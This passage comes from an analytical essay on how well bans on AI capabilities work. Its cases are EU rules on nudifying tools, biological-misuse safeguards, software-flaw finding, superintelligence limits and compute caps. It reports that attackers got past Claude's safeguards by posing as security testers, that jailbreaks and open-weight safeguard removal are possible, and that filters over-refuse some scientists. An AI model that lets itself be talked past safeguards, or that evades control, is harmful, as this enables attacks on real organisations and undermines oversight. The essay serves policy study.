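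Nuclear launch is better evidence for Lamberth and Scharre. The United States, Britain, France and China have all endorsed a limit on this use of AI without having to restrict any other. Vaynman and Volpe could answer that a statement is not an arms control agreement, and that they would expect it to lack any means of checking. This is fair, but the promise may not need checking if governments do not want to break it. Their theory is about how states reassure each other, so it explains less about a use that most states would avoid anyway.

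The expert group's work in 2027 and 2028 will be a clearer test of Vaynman and Volpe's forecast. The forecast will have been wrong if Russia and the United States both accept a binding limit on autonomous weapons they would otherwise have built. If the instrument only restates the laws of war, it will not count against the forecast, since neither country would be giving anything up.

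## Capabilities of civilian and general-purpose AI

Only armed forces want autonomous weapons or automatic nuclear launch. Most of the other AI capabilities that people propose to ban come in products anyone can use, and how much civilians would lose from a ban varies widely. They would lose almost nothing from a ban on software that undresses people in photographs, but a ban on systems far beyond human ability might deprive them of more than any earlier technology ban did. If low civilian utility makes bans succeed, restrictions should work best on the undressing software and worst on the most powerful systems.

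### Four places to put a restriction

Developers train a general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot, by adjusting billions of numbers called weights to fit a very large amount of text and images. The same weights that help a student understand vaccines could help someone else make a poison. Developers can train a model to refuse some requests, but the ability usually remains. General-purpose models also aren't built for any single purpose, so a rule like the laser protocol, which covers weapons "specifically designed" to blind, would miss nearly all of them. A restriction has to be based on something other than what the model was designed to do.

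| What the rule restricts | Example | What civilians lose | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | A ban on making sexual images of people without their consent | Almost nothing | People can break it in private |
| Training data | Leaving dangerous viruses out of a biology model | Help with research on those viruses | Someone who has the data can train the model further |
| Access | Blocking some answers for everyone except vetted users | Some legitimate requests | Users can trick the model or lie about who they are |
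| Scale | A cap on the computing power that goes into training | Whatever a larger model would have done | Better methods reach the same ability below the cap |

A company that runs a model on its own computers can monitor how people use it and tighten the rules later. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can download them, remove the safeguards and run the model without being monitored. Open-weight models therefore weaken restrictions on use and access. They also have civilian value, because researchers and small companies can adapt them without sending their data to anyone.

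### Tools that make sexual images

In late December 2025 and early January 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women and children in photographs on the social network X. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days. The European Union then adopted a ban, which the broadcaster DW described as partly a response to incidents with Musk's product.

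The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) records that most member states did not want to change the AI Act's list of prohibited practices when the Commission consulted them in 2025. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the Commission's proposal of November 2025 did not include the ban either. The member states' Council and the European Parliament both added it in March 2026, and it has applied since 2 December.

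Article 5 of the Act, whose amended text appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), now contains two prohibitions. One covers realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of an identifiable person who has not explicitly consented, and the other covers child sexual abuse material. A company may not sell or launch an AI system if making such material is its intended purpose, or if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks adequate safeguards. Users violate these prohibitions only if they set out to make the material.

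The second test applies to general-purpose models without banning them. The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which explain its purpose, state that the prohibition should not stop companies from developing image generation. A company can comply by cleaning its training data, training the model to refuse or filtering the model's output. Clothes-fitting apps and medical imaging remain lawful. As with chemical weapons, the ban is worded carefully so that civilians lose almost nothing, and no army has a use for the banned tools.

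The ban has not yet had a visible effect on supply. On the morning it took effect, nine of the ten most-visited sites that undress people in photographs were still reachable in Germany and Italy, Mantzarlis (2026) reported in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*. *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) reported that the tenth, which operated under Estonian law, appeared to be down. A first-day count cannot show whether the ban will work, but researchers can compare later traffic with October's, when the sites had 6.3 million visits from the EU out of more than 38 million worldwide.

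Those visits also show a weakness in the claim about civilian utility. Lawmakers gave no weight to what users would lose, and few people would say they should have, but the demand still exists and pays for the sites. Sandberg's version of the claim is that bans work when hardly anyone *wants* the thing, so it gives no reason to expect an easy success here. A ban on something harmful and popular is more like the bans on recreational drugs that he lists among the failures than the ban on blinding lasers, which only a few armies and manufacturers cared about.

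Violations are also hard to prove, even though the sites advertise openly. Mantzarlis tested ten sites with an AI-generated picture, so as not to undress a real person. None rejected it because of its content, eight began to undress it without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. But the picture showed no identifiable person, so making those nudes was not in itself illegal. The sites ask users to tick a box confirming consent, and an outsider cannot easily tell whether anything else protects people whose photographs are uploaded. Mantzarlis concludes that regulators need to see how the sites process images or to have a legal way to test them with donated photographs.

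Outsiders can easily supply the tools. At least two of the sites send photographs to a model they label as Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The regulation requires developers to make corrections after release only as far as is reasonable given how they distributed the model, and nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have copied. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) want the rules to cover the misuse of open-weight models and also "gateway" sites, which link to the tools from pages about named people. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 46 women and four men depicted in sexual deepfakes or associated with them. Much of that total comes from associations, since only eight members, all women, had manipulated images online at the time.

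Many of the sites are small and offshore, so enforcement has to go through the companies they depend on. Mantzarlis found that the sites relied on Google and on Cloudflare, which delivers and protects websites. The Commission has formally asked Apple, Google and Meta what they are doing to stop the tools from spreading, according to NewsIreland.EU, and fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. National regulators are less ready. Austria's Green party complained in a press release that the country had not yet named the authority responsible (Grüne 2026).

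### Social scoring and the other practices the EU prohibits

The rest of Article 5 has applied since February 2025, but regulators could enforce it only from August 2026. It bans social scoring, which means rating people over time by their behaviour or personal traits in ways that lead to unjustified treatment or to treatment in unrelated parts of life. It also bans AI that manipulates people into harming themselves, the collection of face images from the internet or security cameras to build recognition databases, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools.

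The drafters again separated the banned uses of AI from similar, useful ones. A bank may still use AI to judge whether a customer can repay a loan, and emotion recognition remains lawful at work for medical or safety reasons. Software that detects a tired pilot is outside the ban because the Act does not count fatigue as an emotion. The boundaries therefore depend heavily on circumstances. *Prohibited practices*, from Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, describes the test as a case-by-case assessment, and the Commission's guidelines on it are not binding. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* adds that a practice outside the prohibition may still break other laws, such as the EU's data protection rules.

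The ban on police use of live facial recognition in public places shows that a ban can end up with exceptions when a user with influence over the law values the technology. Governments kept exceptions for finding trafficking victims, preventing terrorist attacks and locating people suspected of serious crimes. Police interest in the technology, which resembles armies' interest in weapons, explains these exceptions better than civilian interests do.

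It is too early to judge whether companies comply. Denmark's digital agency announced in September that it had finished its first inspections, which covered telemarketing and other businesses (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026)). Few European companies are known to have wanted to run a social scoring system, so compliance with that prohibition would be weak evidence that the law restrained anyone. Emotion recognition will be a better test, because companies were selling it to call centres and employers before the ban.

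### Help with designing pathogens and toxins

Civilians have no need for help making biological weapons, and the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention already obliges states to prevent anyone under their jurisdiction from making them. But the knowledge that could help an attacker is largely the same knowledge that researchers use to develop vaccines and antiviral drugs. Governments have not tried to ban biological AI. Instead, they and AI companies have mostly looked for ways to keep a small, dangerous part of this knowledge from people who might misuse it.

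Developers can limit a model's dangerous capabilities by leaving the dangerous material out of its training data. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, did this with Evo 2, a model released in 2025 and trained on the DNA of more than 100,000 species. It excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and the model performed poorly on those viruses as a result. This most affected scientists who study the viruses in order to fight them. The exclusion is also reversible, since someone with suitable data and expertise can train an open model further.

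In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested the same idea on language models by filtering documents about biological threats out of the training text for models with 6.9 billion weights. The filtered models did about as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated subjects, so ordinary users lost almost nothing. The filtered models also resisted up to 300 million tokens (pieces of text) of further training on the missing material. But they could still use dangerous information that someone supplied in the conversation, and a model connected to a search engine might find such information itself.

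Biosecurity researchers have proposed a broader version, in which most biological data would stay open and only vetted scientists could get the small share on the properties that make viruses most dangerous. The proposal is based on the safety levels that laboratories already use for handling germs. Like the schedules in the Chemical Weapons Convention, it would put the strictest controls on whatever has the fewest legitimate users.

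The other way is to control who gets answers. In May 2025 Anthropic began running Claude Opus 4 with filters that check conversations for help with chemical and biological weapons, because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training to make them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at the company, reports tests of an earlier version of the filters. They cut the success rate of 10,000 artificial attempts to trick the model from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent. The share of ordinary requests refused rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running the model took about 24 per cent more computing power.

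Refusals may affect some users much more than others, which the average refusal rate doesn't show. Suppose one conversation in a thousand comes from a scientist who works with dangerous microbes. If the filters refused every one of those scientists, the overall refusal rate would rise by only 0.1 percentage points. The harm to biology could therefore be large even though the average barely changes, which is why companies have begun to exempt vetted researchers.

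Governments have done less than the companies. The EU requires developers of the most capable general models to assess and reduce serious risks, and its code of practice, published in July 2025, includes chemical and biological weapons among them. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has had the power to demand documents and access to models, order corrections, and fine a developer up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). The unit that evaluates the models has 36 staff (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). The rules require developers to manage the risk but do not prohibit them from building the capability.

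Screening DNA orders is a separate safeguard that applies after the AI has given its answer. An attacker needs DNA to build a pathogen from a design, and many companies that make DNA to order check requests against lists of dangerous sequences. Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* in October 2025 that AI-designed variants of known toxins could get past some of this screening, and suppliers then updated their software to catch most of them. Screening places little burden on ordinary customers, but not every supplier does it.

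Armies are unlikely to resist any of these measures, because states with nuclear weapons lost little by giving up biological ones and all governments have reason to fear bioterrorism. The weak points are detection and outside supply. A company can monitor requests to the models it hosts, but nobody can monitor requests to a copy running on a user's own computer. A restriction could hold among the leading companies for years and still fail once an open-weight model of similar ability appears.

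### Finding flaws in software

Defenders look for software flaws to repair them, using the same search that attackers use to break in. A ban on AI that is good at this search would therefore take away at least as much from defenders as from attackers. In August 2025, at the final of a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, automated systems found 54 of the flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted. The average cost was about $152 per task, far below what a human expert would charge.

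General-purpose AI also helps attackers. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used its model Claude to attack about thirty organisations, and that the AI had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work. The attackers got past Claude's safeguards partly by posing as a security company testing its customers' defences. A rule that allows defensive work gives attackers a reason to describe their work as defensive, and the model usually cannot check whether that is true.

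One EU member state suggested a narrower rule, a ban on AI systems intended to develop or spread malware. The European Commission said in its May 2026 report that other European laws seemed to cover the risk well enough, though it flagged the idea for further monitoring. Because the proposed ban depended on intent, it would probably not have affected defenders, but it also would not have covered the general models that the November attackers and most other people use. The controls on intrusion software were too broad instead, because their drafters defined the software by what it does, which meant the controls applied to researchers as well.

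Finding software flaws is also a poor candidate for a ban on every other question. Intelligence agencies and military hackers collect unknown flaws and would lose a valuable weapon under a ban. They work in secret, so rivals would rarely detect a violation, and inspections would require letting a foreign government examine the systems a country most wants to protect. Anyone with an open-weight model could supply the ability to find flaws. Vaynman and Volpe count cyber weapons among the technologies on which states have failed to agree.

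Companies have therefore restricted access by type of user. In February 2026, OpenAI started a programme that gives verified security professionals versions of its models that refuse fewer requests. Defenders keep most of the benefit, while an attacker has to pass an identity check or use a weaker model. This works only while the best public models are clearly behind the restricted ones. Even a temporary lead helps, because a defender who finds a flaw first can repair it for every user who installs the update, making the flaw much less useful to an attacker.

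### Systems far beyond human ability

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly every mental task. The institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* gives two conditions for lifting it: "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably", and strong public support. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counted more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates. The statement includes no definition that an inspector could apply and does not specify how the prohibition would be enforced.

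Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, leaders of OpenAI, which builds such systems, have since proposed limits of their own. On 30 November 2026 they suggested that AI laboratories agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The limits would change over time, and a laboratory could pass each one only after showing that it had adequate safeguards. Altman and Brockman added that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

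Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on to the N words that actually come next, its perplexity is

exp(−(1/N) · Σ ln pᵢ)

A model that gave three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 would have a perplexity of 4, as if it had been choosing each time among four equally likely words. A lower perplexity means better predictions. A limit might require proof of safety before anyone trains a model whose perplexity on an agreed text would fall below a set number.

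Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He offered to collaborate but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A limit on perplexity would also push laboratories towards reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error on tasks. A model can become much better at programming that way without predicting text any better, so its perplexity would hardly change. Yet the limit would leave civilians free to use any existing model, so they would lose far less than under a cap on AI in general.

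Supporters of a prohibition argue that civilians would lose little, because narrower AI would remain. The Future of Life Institute maintains that AI tools could fuel a "pro-human AI renaissance" and help to solve the most pressing problems. *Keep the Future Human* (2025), by the institute's executive director, Anthony Aguirre, argues that the danger comes from combining high intelligence, broad generality and autonomy, and that systems with only one or two of these qualities could provide most of what people want. The best example is AlphaFold, which only predicts the shapes of proteins and earned its developers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

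The reply is that even a small share of the benefit could be enormous. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested that powerful AI might compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. In a 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that delay would mean more deaths, since about 170,000 people die every day and such a system might save many of them. He also sees a case for a short pause at the last stage, when developers could study the finished system. On this view, AlphaFold proves little, because it solved a problem that people had already defined, whereas a general system could choose the problems and do the research.

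In the earlier inequality, the civilian utility of superintelligence, c, is the benefit it would give civilians beyond what the best permitted AI would give them. If narrower AI provided nine-tenths of the benefit, c would be the remaining tenth, and a tenth of a century's medical progress is still more than civilians gave up in any earlier ban. Nobody can reliably estimate how much of the benefit narrower AI would provide. Both sides also have reasons to exaggerate, since the institute is campaigning for a prohibition and Amodei's company would be among the first to profit from superintelligence.

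A government that expects to lose control of a superintelligent system has nothing to gain from building one, so both c and the military value, m, are negative for it. It would refrain regardless of what its rivals did, as most governments seem to do with automatic nuclear launch. A government that expects to stay in control might see more military value in superintelligence than in any earlier weapon, and would fear a rival getting there first. Whether a prohibition could hold therefore depends more on what governments believe about the danger than on how useful narrower AI is. Governments are far from agreeing about that danger. Bruun and colleagues found that many of the international discussions of AI and security in 2025 were still at the stage of settling terms and identifying concerns.

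### Whether counting chips would expose a violation

Most proposals to limit the largest AI systems rely on computing power, because it is the most physical part of the technology. A few companies design the specialised chips, and one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes most of the best ones. Aguirre proposes capping training at 10²⁷ operations. The EU already presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, which triggers paperwork and safety duties rather than a cap.

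The next table estimates how visible a training run would be. The estimates are for a 90-day run on Nvidia's H100, a chip introduced in 2022 that can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. They assume that training achieves 40 per cent of that speed and that each chip, with its cooling and other equipment, uses 1.4 kilowatts.

| Operations in the run | Chips needed | Electricity |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | About 32,000 | 45 megawatts |
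| 10²⁵ | About 3,200 | 4.5 megawatts |
| 10²⁴ | About 320 | 0.45 megawatts |

A site that draws 45 megawatts is hard to hide. Since 2025, the research group Epoch AI has published estimates of the size of major data centres, based partly on satellite photographs of their cooling equipment. By contrast, 320 chips would fit in an ordinary building and use no more electricity than some supermarkets.

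The same ability needs less computing power every year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) estimates that better methods reduce the amount needed about sixfold a year. At that rate, a result that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁴ in a little over two and a half years, moving the run from the top row of the table to the bottom one. Newer chips would shorten the time further. A fixed cap on computing power therefore gets weaker every year, and regulators who lowered it to keep up would begin to restrict universities and ordinary companies.

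Compute thresholds already miss some of the most capable models. Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that were the most advanced available. He added that public estimates of the computing power used to train them had usually been too high. Outsiders who count a company's chips can therefore estimate roughly how much computing power it could use for training, but may still badly misjudge how much it has used.

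The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, estimated in June 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Even 10,000 chips would be enough for a training run of 10²⁵ operations in about a month. American lawmakers have proposed requiring chips to report their location, which would make smuggling harder but would not reveal what the chips were being used for.

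Checking whether a data centre is training a forbidden model requires access to it, because the same chips can also answer customers' questions and the two activities look much alike from a satellite. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check. One relies on security features built into the chips, two on monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually be confident of compliance with rules on the use of thousands of advanced chips, but much of the equipment does not exist yet or has not been tested against deliberate attack.

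The inspections would also bring back the problem that Coe and Vaynman describe. A data centre may hold a company's most valuable model weights, its customers' records and perhaps military work, and a rival government's inspector might learn about all of this. Monitoring devices that report only whether a run exceeds a limit could reduce the exposure, if both governments trusted them.

A cap on the total number of chips each developer holds would probably stay effective longer than a cap on single training runs. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it for the experiments that produce better methods. Having fewer chips would therefore slow gains in efficiency. But companies use the same chips to serve hundreds of millions of people, so a limit tight enough to slow research would also leave less computing power for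 hospitals, schools and businesses. A cap on chips would not restrict sexual-image tools or a downloaded model that can help with biology, since both run on a handful of chips.
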